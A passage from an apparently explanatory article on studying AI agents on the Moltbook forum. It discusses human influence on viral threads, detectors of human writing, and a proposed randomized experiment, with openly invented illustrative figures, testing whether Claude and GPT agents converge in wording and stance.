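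Li also notes that the themes became less common after the restart. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0% of the total, which Li interprets as a sign that they depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions rather than to operators, fell even more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. New agents or fading novelty could explain both declines. People probably started some of the famous threads, but timing alone can't show how many, or who chose the words.

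Human writing may now be easier to detect from the text alone. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3% of sampled texts whose prose a model had written or edited. Those texts often began as complete human drafts, so a person's influence would probably be harder to detect when an operator had given only a one-line request. Nobody appears to have run these detectors on Moltbook's archive.

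### An experiment with random assignment

No published study appears to have tracked convergence between model families on a live forum. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* comes closest, since it follows wording over several months, but it compares submolts rather than families. Lin and colleagues compared families, but they measured how much agents' language changed, not whether the families moved towards each other.

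A controlled experiment could avoid most of the problems by deciding at random which agents meet. Researchers would set up many private copies of a forum and use fixed versions of models such as Claude and GPT. They would run every persona file on both models and randomly assign the agents to one of three conditions. In the no-contact condition, agents would receive the same instructions and topics as the others but never see another agent's text. In same-family forums, agents would meet only agents from their own model family. In mixed forums, the two families would read and answer each other.

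Before and after, every agent would write a post on the same set of subjects, and the researchers would compare Claude's posts with GPT's within each condition. These invented results show how the conditions would separate the causes:

| Condition | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Same-family forums | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Mixed forums | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

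Here, 0.03 of the rise would have happened without any contact. Another 0.05 comes from talking to any other agents, perhaps because both families drift towards similar subjects in self-play. The remaining 0.07 comes from contact with the other family. Without same-family forums for comparison, the estimated effect of mixing would be 0.12, nearly twice the true figure.

The researchers could then compare Claude agents in one mixed forum with GPT agents in a different one. If the families were more alike only within the same forum, each forum would have developed its own vocabulary. If they were also more alike across forums, the families would have converged more generally.

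The number of forums matters more than the number of agents, because agents in one forum influence each other and don't count as independent cases. If the change in similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05 across identical forums, 20 forums per condition would give a standard error of about 0.016 for the difference between two conditions. An effect of 0.07 would be clear, but one of 0.02 could easily be chance.

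Some mixed forums should have 10% Claude agents, some 50% and some 90%, with the same total number of posts. If agents adopt the most common wording, the minority family should shift more in the uneven forums, whichever family it is. If Claude agents influence GPT agents more than the reverse, GPT agents should shift more even in the evenly divided forums. The researchers should also vary how often each family's posts appear in the feed while keeping the number of agents constant.

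To measure stance, the researchers would privately ask copies of each agent about the four items in the stance scheme, then delete each copy so that the agent doesn't remember the questions. One copy would answer before the agent joins the forum. Three more would answer afterwards: one with the forum conversation still in its context, one in a new session with the agent's current files, and one in a new session with its original files restored. As with a claim made in a single thread, the later answers would show whether a change depends on the conversation or on the files. The answers with the original files should match those from before the forum, apart from chance variation. If they don't, the developer has probably altered the model during the study, and the comparison is unreliable. The same four tests would work for vocabulary if the copies were asked to write about memory resets instead.

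Researchers could run a smaller version on Moltbook. They could enrol their own agents, with known models and persona files, and have their own software withhold other agents' posts from a randomly chosen half. This would test agents under real conditions without needing Moltbook's cooperation, but it would only measure the overall effect of reading Moltbook. To find out whether GPT agents were picking up Claude's words, the researchers would still need to know which models had written the posts in the feed.
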